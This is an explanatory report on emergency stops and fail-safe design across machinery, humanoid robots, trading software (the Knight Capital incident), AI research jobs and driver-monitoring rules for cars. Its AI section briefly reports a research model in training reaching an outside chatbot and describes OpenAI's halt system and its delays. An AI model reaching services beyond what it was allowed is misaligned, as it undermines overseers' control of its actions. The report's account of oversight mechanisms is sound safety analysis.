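$T$ includes the response times of the sensor and the controller as well as the braking time, so an arm that brakes quickly still needs a large cell if its electronics are slow. An engineer can calculate $T$ for a new machine or measure it. If the engineer measures it, they must use the longest of ten measurements. If the brakes later wear and the stop takes 0.7 seconds rather than 0.5, a person can reach the robot 0.2 seconds before it stops, unless the allowances cover the difference. The slower stop would not be apparent until someone measured it again.

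The standard speed for someone reaching in is 2,000 mm per second, because hands move faster than feet. At that speed, a hand travels 400 mm during a stopping time of 0.2 seconds. If the calculated distance is more than 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate it with the walking speed, but may not use a distance below 500 mm.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) covers only people aged 14 and over and does not account for running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cross the 800 mm gap in 0.2 seconds, well before the robot in the example had stopped.

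The 2024 edition also covers mobile machines, by adding the distance the hazard travels while stopping. For example, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second might need 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake steadily to a halt. The robot travels 0.45 metres in that time, and a person walking towards it keeps moving too, so the person must be at least 1.25 metres away when the robot detects them, before allowances.

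### Machines that fall when the power goes

All of this assumes that a machine without power stays where it is. If only a hoist's motor is holding up an engine block, the block falls when the power is cut. The usual solution is a brake that springs clamp shut and electricity holds open, so that a power cut locks the load in place. A lifting magnet needs a battery, or permanent magnets that grip without current. With this extra hardware, the machine stays safe when its power is cut.

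A two-legged robot is harder to fix this way because it must constantly adjust its balance to stay upright. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you." If a robot 1.8 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. The fall could injure someone up to 1.8 metres away, even if they were outside the robot's reach when it stopped.

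A Category 2 stop would keep such a robot standing, but an emergency stop has to end with the power off. One compromise would be a Category 1 stop in which the robot kneels or sits down before the power goes off. That fails if a knee joint has broken. The German company Neura Robotics has built its 176-pound humanoid to try to recover its balance and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself rather than topple. Robots from the American company Agility work behind Plexiglas at a car-parts factory, so a fall is unlikely to hurt anyone. Enclosing the robot is the most convincing of these options for now, but it defeats the purpose of a robot meant to work beside people.

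In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its general standard for industrial robots, and added its earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. That May it also approved work on ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for machines that have to balance. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO's project listing, *Robotics*, shows it at the committee-draft stage, so its requirements can still change. The standard applies to robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't cover household robots.

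Many of the robots that the standard is meant for will probably be at work before it exists. China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an official there expected more than 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027, as Cyprus News Agency reported in *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026). It provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck. Where relevant, the machine must send the supervisor information and raise an alert when a dangerous situation is developing. The supervisory function can only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position. These commands must work only while the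 supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

Restricting the supervisor in this way makes sense because stopping a truck on a warehouse floor rarely makes things worse, whereas steering one from another room could easily go wrong. Like the press's wiring, the rule about the supervisory function is also fail-safe, since losing the link to the supervisor stops the truck.

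The rules for AI inside these machines are less settled. An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it delays until August 2028 the rules for AI built into products such as machinery. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a critical commentary, explains that the amendment also took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, according to Social Europe, a forklift's AI braking system has to meet general machinery law but no equivalent of the Act's requirements on matters such as data governance.

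### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Software that trades shares can be harder to stop than it looks, even though it has no moving parts. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US financial regulator, the SEC, describes how Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had trouble stopping its software on 1 August 2012.

On 27 July, Knight started loading new code onto the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders when the customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter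 it relied on to do this and did not retest the function.

At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had 89 minutes to fix the problem before the wrong orders began.

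When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously, however many shares it had already bought or sold. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

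Over the next 45 minutes, the technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Reverting is often a sensible response to a bad update, but the previous version contained Power Peg, so those servers began to malfunction too.

By about 10:15, when the orders stopped, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion, which it would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

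Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace the account passed its limit within the first second. The pace was presumably slower before the team removed the new code, but even at a tenth of the average, the account would have passed the limit in less than ten seconds. An automatic block could have enforced the limit, but a person watching a screen would have been too slow. Knight already had such a block elsewhere, which shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

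A person could still have cut the loss considerably by disconnecting the router after five minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight's staff therefore tried to diagnose the problem first. The operator of a mechanical press can hit the emergency stop without knowing why the ram is moving. Knight's hesitation is understandable, since the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would have let down customers whose orders were fine. That is a good reason to decide in advance when to disconnect a system, while nobody is under pressure.

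### What trading firms have to build

American rules already required much of this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors or duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that year, but because of a drafting mistake it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

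Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). This was less than 3% of what the accident itself had cost. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that other brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. EU law has been more explicit about a kill switch since 2018, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use.

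### Halting AI agents

OpenAI had a similar problem with an automatic stop in September 2026. Its monitoring system detected that a research model in training had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

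OpenAI has since built a central system for halting research jobs, called Control Room. NDTV quotes the company as saying that a halt order stops a job's progress within 35 seconds. Every job has an identification number. Before the software that runs a model generates any output, it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring program has ordered a halt, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for that job. The halt does not depend on the job obeying a shutdown instruction, so a program that has crashed or malfunctioned cannot delay it.

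The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them centrally at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The delay matters more when more agents are running. If a job had 1,000 agents, each acting every five seconds, they could take 7,000 more actions after the order to stop.

Control Room is also fail-safe. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if the service breaks down or someone attacks it, all requests to the models fail until it recovers. This was already in place for research on OpenAI's most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days. The company accepts that one broken service can halt its research. This is a reasonable trade for training runs, because a pause mostly wastes time and money. It would be a poor one for a model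 helping to run a hospital, where losing the model's output could be dangerous.

The decision to order a halt usually takes longer than the halt itself. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was false and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the response would last just over an hour, and Control Room's 35 seconds would be about 1% of it.

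The rule makes stopping the default when there is doubt, a default the pipeline operators in Michigan lacked. But OpenAI had announced the rule before the two and a half hours in September, so either it did not apply to that run or people did not follow it. A default to stop is more reliable when the machinery carries it out, as the springs do on a press. Control Room allows this because a monitoring program can trigger the halt itself. False alarms would then interrupt more runs, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens.

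### Open orders and half-finished work

Stopping a trading program does not cancel the orders it has already sent. The exchange still holds them and may fill them an hour later, when nobody is managing the result. The EU rule therefore requires firms to be able to cancel orders, not just switch off the software. Completed trades are harder to undo because the other party now owns the shares or the money. Knight's positions kept gaining and losing value after the router had stopped. Its own trades had also distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. To get close to a safe state, the firm still had to trade out of its positions, which required working systems and people who understood what it was holding.

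Many other programs also leave work half done when stopped. Galtea's *Cancel a job*, the instructions for an AI testing service, says that a cancelled job stops at its next checkpoint and that whatever it has already created stays in place. That is harmless for test conversations, but an AI agent moving customer records between two databases might delete some from the old one before copying them to the new one. If someone halts it then, those records are missing from both databases, and restarting the agent from the beginning could make things worse.

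Programmers can partly solve this problem by grouping steps so that they all take effect together or not at all. A bank transfer works this way, so a crash halfway through does not take money from one account without paying it into the other. Steps that involve different companies' systems often cannot be grouped, so the program needs a log of what it has done and a prepared way to reverse each step.

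A software version of the Category 1 stop would let an agent finish or undo its current step before losing access. But if the model itself has gone wrong, its operators can hardly rely on it to clean up. Ordinary code has to do that, and it must keep running after the halt, as a magnetic chuck keeps its grip when the spindle stops. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that under Control Room, the program around the model may continue after a halt, without any further model output. Such a program could cancel open orders or restore a saved copy of a database. It could not take back an e-mail or a payment to a stranger, so a person has to approve actions like those beforehand.

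## Keeping the driver awake and attentive

An emergency stop works only if somebody is alert enough to press it. In a Level 2 car that person is the driver, who is unlikely, on Bainbridge's evidence, to stay attentive throughout a long journey. Carmakers therefore fit monitoring systems that use the driver's steering, hands, eyes or head to detect whether the driver is awake and attentive. If the driver seems drowsy or distracted, the car gives a warning, and some cars eventually stop by themselves.

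### How a car judges its driver

A drowsy driver makes fewer small steering corrections than a rested one, lets the car drift, and then pulls it back with a large, quick movement. Software can detect this from the steering angle and from a forward camera, which shows the car wandering more within its lane. The method works badly in towns, where drivers steer constantly for other reasons. It also works badly when driver-assistance software is steering, because the software then makes the small corrections, and they can't be used to tell whether the driver is drowsy.

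A camera pointed at the driver's face avoids that problem. One common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyelids are closed. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, counts a single closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 to 72 metres in that time.

The same camera can detect inattention from where the driver is looking. Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues explain in *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS* that Euro NCAP tests two kinds of glance. In an "owl" movement, the driver turns the whole head, perhaps towards a passenger. In a "lizard" movement, the face stays forward and only the eyes drop, typically to a phone in the lap. Head tracking is enough to detect owl movements, but to detect lizard movements the software must follow the eyes, including through glasses and in poor light.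 Many cars also check for hands on the wheel by measuring the slight force they exert, although a relaxed grip may not exert enough to register.

According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess mental disengagement. A camera would probably have classed Doty as attentive, since he seems to have been looking at the train.

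### The European drowsiness test

All new cars in the EU have needed a drowsiness warning since July 2024, unless their top speed is 70 km/h or less. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how manufacturers must test it. The test uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1, extremely alert, to 9, fighting sleep. The car must warn the driver by level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. The system switches on above 70 km/h and must begin monitoring within five minutes. It must work at least on divided multi-lane roads with visible lane markings.

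Manufacturers test the system on people because no machine can imitate a drowsy driver convincingly. At least ten participants drive in a simulator, or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver with pedals. Once they start to feel sleepy, they rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the warnings during the test, since an alarm might wake the participant before the next rating. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. The system has missed a case if a participant reaches 8 without a warning and the next rating is also at least 8.

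Each participant's sensitivity is the share of drowsy episodes that the system caught:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct warnings}}{\text{correct warnings} + \text{misses}}$$

A system must detect an average of more than 40% of drowsiness episodes across participants, or more than 35% if the test takes place on an open road. Manufacturers may instead use a statistical criterion meant to show that the system works at least modestly for nearly everyone. The Commission set low requirements because drowsiness affects people differently and the technology was immature.

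Ten participants are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If each has one drowsy episode, the system must catch at least five of the ten to pass a simulator test. A system with a true sensitivity of 30% would pass by luck about 15% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 50% would fail about 38% of the time. On an open road, four catches are enough, so the 30% system would pass about 35% of the time.

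The larger gap is that the test sets no limit on false alarms. Manufacturers have a general duty to minimise errors, but acceptance depends only on sensitivity, so a device that warned everybody every five minutes would score 100% on the numerical criteria alone. Manufacturers also exclude any participant who had neither a correct warning nor a miss, along with that person's false alarms.

### What false alarms do to a warning

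Suppose some cars record 10,000 five-minute intervals, or about 833 hours of driving, and the drivers are drowsy in 2% of them. The system detects 40% of the drowsy intervals, the legal minimum sensitivity for a simulator test, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the alert ones. The 2% and 5% rates are assumptions.

| Driver's state | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy (200 intervals) | 80 | 120 |
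| Alert (9,800 intervals) | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 80 of the 570 warnings are right, or 14%. A driver who has noticed that six warnings in seven are wrong has a decent reason to ignore the next one. In general, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of intervals in which the driver is drowsy, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Doubling the sensitivity to 80% would raise the share only to 25%. To make half the warnings right without improving the sensitivity, the manufacturer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%. So the number that the EU leaves open has more influence on whether drivers believe the warning than the number it regulates.

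The same system's warnings would be far more reliable in a lorry at night. If the driver were drowsy in 20% of intervals, the system would give 800 correct warnings and 400 false ones, so two-thirds would be right. Results from professional night drivers may therefore overstate how reliable its warnings will be when it is used mostly by commuters.

Drivers may switch off the alarms, but the alarms come back on the next time the car starts. The manufacturer can add a condition, so a short stop for petrol may not restore them.

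### Warnings for distraction

Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has also needed a distraction warning, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. This warning requires a camera, according to Fitzharris and colleagues. The car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A driver looking at a phone can therefore travel 82 metres before the warning at 49 km/h, compared with 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h.

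A driver who looks away for two seconds at a time to type a message would never reach either limit. Euro NCAP's 2026 tests therefore require a response when short glances away from the road total ten seconds within any 30-second period. The tests also include criteria for false alerts per hour, which monitoring based on steering patterns alone is not good enough to meet. Euro NCAP has no legal force, but carmakers advertise its star ratings, and a car now needs driver monitoring to earn five stars.

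In March 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted regulations for both of the EU's warnings, Regulation 182 on drowsiness and Regulation 183 on distraction, and expected them to take effect on 20 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026). The proposal for Regulation 182, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, followed the EU's drowsiness rule, so the regulation may share that rule's leniency about false alarms. Work on a revised version of Regulation 182 had begun before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* lists suggested improvements from Australia and a paper on how long a system may delay its warning.

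### From a warning to an automatic stop

When software is steering, a driver who ignores every warning leaves nobody supervising the car. The original text of Regulation 171 therefore ends its warnings with a stop. If a driver looks away and doesn't look back, the latest times for each step, and how far the car has gone at 130 km/h, are:

| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
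|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Order the driver to take control | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin an automatic stop | 650 m |

Manufacturers can act sooner or skip steps. If the car then slows at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 12 seconds and 217 metres to stop. It may stop in its lane. A car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, when possible and safe.

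Drivers get more time with their hands off the wheel than with their eyes off the road. The first request to hold the wheel comes after five seconds with no hands on it, or after ten if the camera confirms that the driver is still watching the road. The stronger request follows within another ten seconds, and the automatic stop begins within ten seconds of that. A driver who keeps looking ahead can therefore go up to 30 seconds without touching the wheel before the car begins to stop.

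This sequence suits a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep, because the car would otherwise keep going until it hit something. It helps much less when a driver glances away at the wrong moment. If Doty had looked away just as the crossing lights came into view, at least five seconds before the crash, a car that met the UN's minimum might have made its first request at about the moment it reached the train.

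A driver can also reset the count by looking back for as little as 0.2 seconds, though the manufacturer must require longer where the situation calls for it. Manufacturers must address repeated glances away, for example with an immediate warning, but the text has no equivalent of Euro NCAP's threshold of ten seconds in 30. The penalty for persistent inattention is also mild. After more than one automatic stop has begun, the system must stay off only until the driver restarts the car.

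### Taking the hands off the wheel

The original text left its paragraphs on hands-off driving blank. The first set of amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), filled them in. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the change as letting some systems skip the request for hands on the wheel and some start manoeuvres themselves. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted a second set, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. It extends manoeuvres started by the car to roads other than motorways and to hands-off driving, and strengthens the monitoring in exchange.

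GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring driver assistance too close to full automation. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough before the rules changed again. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to repair defects in the last, which is a fair description of the process but not the evidence China had asked for.

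A further proposal, from May 2026, would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Such roads would need at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no level junctions or crossings. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the car would have to confirm those features for at least the next 500 metres or 30 seconds, and prompt the driver to hold the wheel at least seven seconds (about 250 metres at 130 km/h) before the features ended.

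The case for hands-off driving is that where drivers look matters more than whether they hold the wheel. Someone can hold the wheel while reading a message, and a good camera will catch that where a steering sensor won't. Part of the case against it is that drivers lose the feel of the steering and may take longer to respond. If getting their hands back to the wheel takes an extra half-second, the car covers another 18 metres at 130 km/h.

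The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, relied heavily on camera monitoring of the driver when it approved a European version of Tesla's FSD Supervised for hands-free use in 2026, after more than 18 months of tests. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* attributes the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". RDW considers the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. The European software differs from the American version, and RDW told WardsAuto that the two are not comparable.

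By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had driven about 24 million km without any relevant incidents, according to RDW. That is encouraging, but it is far too little driving to compare the system with human drivers on fatal crashes. The average was only about 600 km per car, so many of the owners were probably still getting used to the system. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should help if drivers' attention slips later.

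### What happens after a month

Attention did slip in studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group. In research published in 2020, ten people drove a Volvo for a month with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone.

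In a 2024 study, IIHS gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or roughly one every three miles. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64% because the drivers had learned to respond quickly, usually by nudging the wheel. IIHS concluded that they had learned how to stop the warnings but that this did not make them more attentive. The sample was small and the study could not measure crashes, but it followed the same people over time, which is the right way to look for habituation.

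Trials with working drivers look more favourable to alarms. Fitzharris and colleagues summarise several. Among heavy-vehicle drivers in commercial fleets, in-cab alarms reduced fatigue events by 66%, and adding real-time feedback raised the reduction to 95%. An Australian trial compared four weeks with alarms on and off for 21 drivers, across 2,734 trips. With alarms on, fatigue events fell by 55% and hard braking by 48%. In Ireland, 373 drivers of light commercial vehicles made about a million trips over 22 months. Distraction events fell by more than 50% for half of the drivers and by less for the rest, but the warnings had little effect on phone use or driving while tired.

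Most of these results count events, not crashes. That matters less for drowsiness than for attention to the road, because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading but can't keep their eyelids open while asleep. The fall in hard braking is also harder to dismiss, since drivers don't learn to brake gently to avoid setting off a fatigue alarm. But professional drivers may take an alarm more seriously than private motorists would, because they have an employer. The Irish result is the largest of the three and the least impressive on fatigue, so the reductions in the other two may not carry over to ordinary driving.

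### A cost-benefit ratio built on an assumption

Fitzharris and colleagues also estimate whether the cameras would pay for themselves. They use a sample of 393 crashes in the Australian state of Victoria that put a driver in hospital. After weighting the sample to match the wider population of such crashes, they find that distraction or drowsiness contributed to 39.3%. They assume that monitoring, combined with the automatic braking and lane-keeping that Euro NCAP expects, would reduce the harm in 70% of those cases. At about A$107 a car, they estimate benefits of 2.82 times the cost.

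The 70% figure is a judgement based on separate studies of warnings and braking systems. As the researchers state, nobody has run a field trial of the two combined. Many new cars already have automatic braking, so some of the benefit would come without the camera. One of the researchers works for Seeing Machines, which sells driver monitoring.

Even so, the conclusion holds for effects well below 70%. The ratio is proportional to the assumed effect, so benefits would equal costs at about 25%. The calculation also compares a single year of avoided injuries with the one-off cost of fitting every car, and a camera should last for many years, so a much weaker effect could still justify the expense. But an earlier study by Fitzharris suggested that 20% or fewer of drivers respond properly to a simple one-off drowsiness warning, so a car that only shows a coffee-cup symbol might achieve very little.

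### When the monitoring lets a driver through

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving. In both, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. Shepardson reports for Reuters that three people died and that neither Ford driver tried to brake. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate, according to KTVZ.

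The US accident investigator, the NTSB, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). It concluded that overreliance on automation had contributed, and that Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction and disengagement. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise at excessive speeds and turn off automatic emergency braking while using it. Regulation 171 is stricter on both points. A system can't assist above the country's highest speed limit, and it can become active only when the car's other safety systems, including emergency braking, are working.

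Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures, and that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. The first point is weak, because if everything worked as designed and the car still carried an inattentive driver into a stopped vehicle, the design deserves the criticism. Alcohol is a better answer, because a drunk driver may look straight ahead and pass a camera check that measures only the direction of gaze. Euro NCAP now gives points for detecting impairment by alcohol or drugs, but Fitzharris and colleagues left such detection out of their estimate because nobody has good data on how well it works.

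Tesla's Autopilot raised the same problem on a larger scale. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised several changes to keep drivers engaged. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of them (98.8%) by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

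That figure shows how many cars received the remedy but is little evidence of whether it worked. Unlike the rolling-stop recall, the Autopilot remedy had to change how people behave, which is harder to verify. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened a new one into whether the remedy was adequate. If the Tesla drivers IIHS studied are typical, investigators would learn more by filming drivers for several weeks after the update than by counting how many warnings they answered.

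### Privacy and habituation

A camera that watches a driver's face for an entire journey could reveal where the driver looks, how tired they are, and perhaps who they are. The EU's drowsiness rule is meant to limit this. The system must work without biometric information, including facial recognition, and may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop. It can measure how far an eyelid has dropped without identifying the driver, so the restriction barely limits what it can do.

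Keeping the data inside the car makes crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB wants requirements for crash data recording, and investigators would learn a great deal from knowing where a driver was looking before a collision. A recorder that kept only the last 30 seconds before a crash would give them most of what they need without storing ordinary journeys. Keeping the data inside the vehicle is harder for fleets, because the largest reduction in fatigue came when drivers received feedback as well as alarms, and if a supervisor gives that feedback, the supervisor has to see the data. An employer can justify sharing the data for a driver of a 40-tonne lorry more easily than an insurer could for a private motorist.

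Another common objection is that drivers start to ignore the alarms. The false-alarm calculation suggests that they are often right to, and the European rule lets them switch the warnings off. In the Australian trial, however, 81% of drivers said the alarms weren't annoying, though four weeks is too short to settle the matter. Warnings that escalate quickly and combine sound, light and vibration also seem to work better than a single symbol. They help when a driver has missed the first warning, but they don't solve the problem of drivers who have decided the system is usually wrong.

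Euro NCAP lets cars rely less on warnings. After the first alert for distraction, a car may stay quiet if it makes its collision warnings and emergency braking more sensitive until the driver looks back at the road. For drowsiness short of sleep, it need not warn the driver at all. Fewer alarms give drivers less chance to get used to them, and a drowsy driver needs rest, which no alarm provides. But more sensitive braking will probably also lead to more needless stops, which, unlike needless alarms, can cause rear-end crashes.

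## Lane-keeping and braking: when to warn and when to act

Sudden, needless braking or steering can cause a crash, so emergency systems wait until a crash looks likely. By then, a driver who gets only a warning may have too little time to respond. The problem is especially hard in lane-keeping, because drivers usually leave a lane on purpose.

### How a car detects a drift

A camera behind the windscreen picks out lane markings as bright stripes on darker tarmac, and software fits a smooth curve to each line. Because the camera's height and tilt are fixed, the software can convert positions in the image into positions on the road. On a flat road, a point at an angle $\varphi$ below the horizon is $h / \tan\varphi$ away, where $h$ is the camera's height. With a camera 1.3 metres up, a marking 10 metres ahead appears 7.4 degrees below the horizon.

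The software then works out the sideways gap $d$ between the tyre and the line. By comparing successive images it also gets the drift speed $v_d$, and so the time left before the tyre touches the line:

$$t = \frac{d}{v_d}$$

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts at 0.5 metres per second, it reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. The camera may not detect the line if it is worn or covered by snow.

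Judging whether the driver meant to leave the lane is harder. An indicator is the best clue, but a firm turn of the wheel and the angle of crossing also help. *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* (Ali, Terranova and colleagues, 2026) identified about 3 million lane changes and 300,000 unintended departures in recordings of everyday driving. Most of the departures crossed the line at less than two degrees. Lane changes were usually steeper, but they became shallower as speed rose, so an unhurried lane change on a motorway without an indicator can look much like a drift.

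Drivers in those recordings made about ten lane changes for every departure. If a system resisted every departure and one in ten lane changes, about half of its interventions would be mistakes.

### What the European rule requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets the requirements for emergency lane-keeping in cars and vans. It requires the system to warn the driver and to correct the vehicle's path, either by steering or by braking individual wheels. A UN regulation based on it took effect on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

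| | Warning | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Type of line | Solid or dashed | Solid only |
| Speeds it must cover | 65 to 130 km/h | 70 to 130 km/h |
| Drift speeds it must cover | 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, or 0.2 to 0.3 m/s above 100 km/h |
| Limit | Warn by the time the tyre is 0.3 m over the line | Keep the tyre from going more than 0.3 m over the line |

These limits apply on straight, flat, dry roads with good markings and clear weather. In the steering test, the driver sets the car drifting at 72 km/h and lets go of the wheel.

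The Commission requires only a warning at dashed lines because drivers may legally cross them and current technology has difficulty detecting whether they mean to. It feared that unnecessary corrections would lead drivers to switch the system off and lose its protection at solid lines too. This compromise is sensible on a motorway but less so on a country road with a dashed centre line, where a sleeping driver may drift into oncoming traffic and the car is only required to warn.

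The driver can switch the system off, but only with at least two deliberate actions, such as selecting a menu option and confirming it. The system turns back on each time the vehicle starts. The manufacturer must let drivers silence the audible warning easily without disabling anything else, so that someone who dislikes the noise can keep the steering correction.

Repeated corrections suggest that nobody is steering. If the car corrects itself twice within three minutes and the driver doesn't steer during the corrections, it must sound an alarm on the second. From the third correction on, each alarm must last at least ten seconds longer than the one before.

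### From the line to 0.3 metres beyond it

At a drift speed of 0.2 metres per second, the tyre takes 1.5 seconds to go from touching the line to 0.3 metres beyond it. At 0.5 metres per second, it takes 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 17 metres. If the warning came as the tyre touched the line, an alert driver might correct the slower drift in time but would probably be too late to correct the faster one.

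The regulation allows the warning to come as late as the 0.3-metre limit. If the driver then takes one second to respond, a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second will be 0.8 metres over the line before the correction starts. This would matter if there were a lorry alongside, though it may not if the car is drifting onto a wide hard shoulder.

A machine can correct the same drift gently because it doesn't need that second. To stop a sideways speed $v_d$ within a distance $s$, it needs a sideways acceleration of

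$$a = \frac{v_d^2}{2s}$$

If the correction takes effect as the tyre touches the line, this comes to 0.42 metres per second squared for the faster drift, or about 4% of gravity, which passengers would hardly feel. If the system waits until the tyre is 0.2 metres over, to be more certain that the driver isn't changing lanes, only 0.1 metres remains, and the car has to correct three times as hard.

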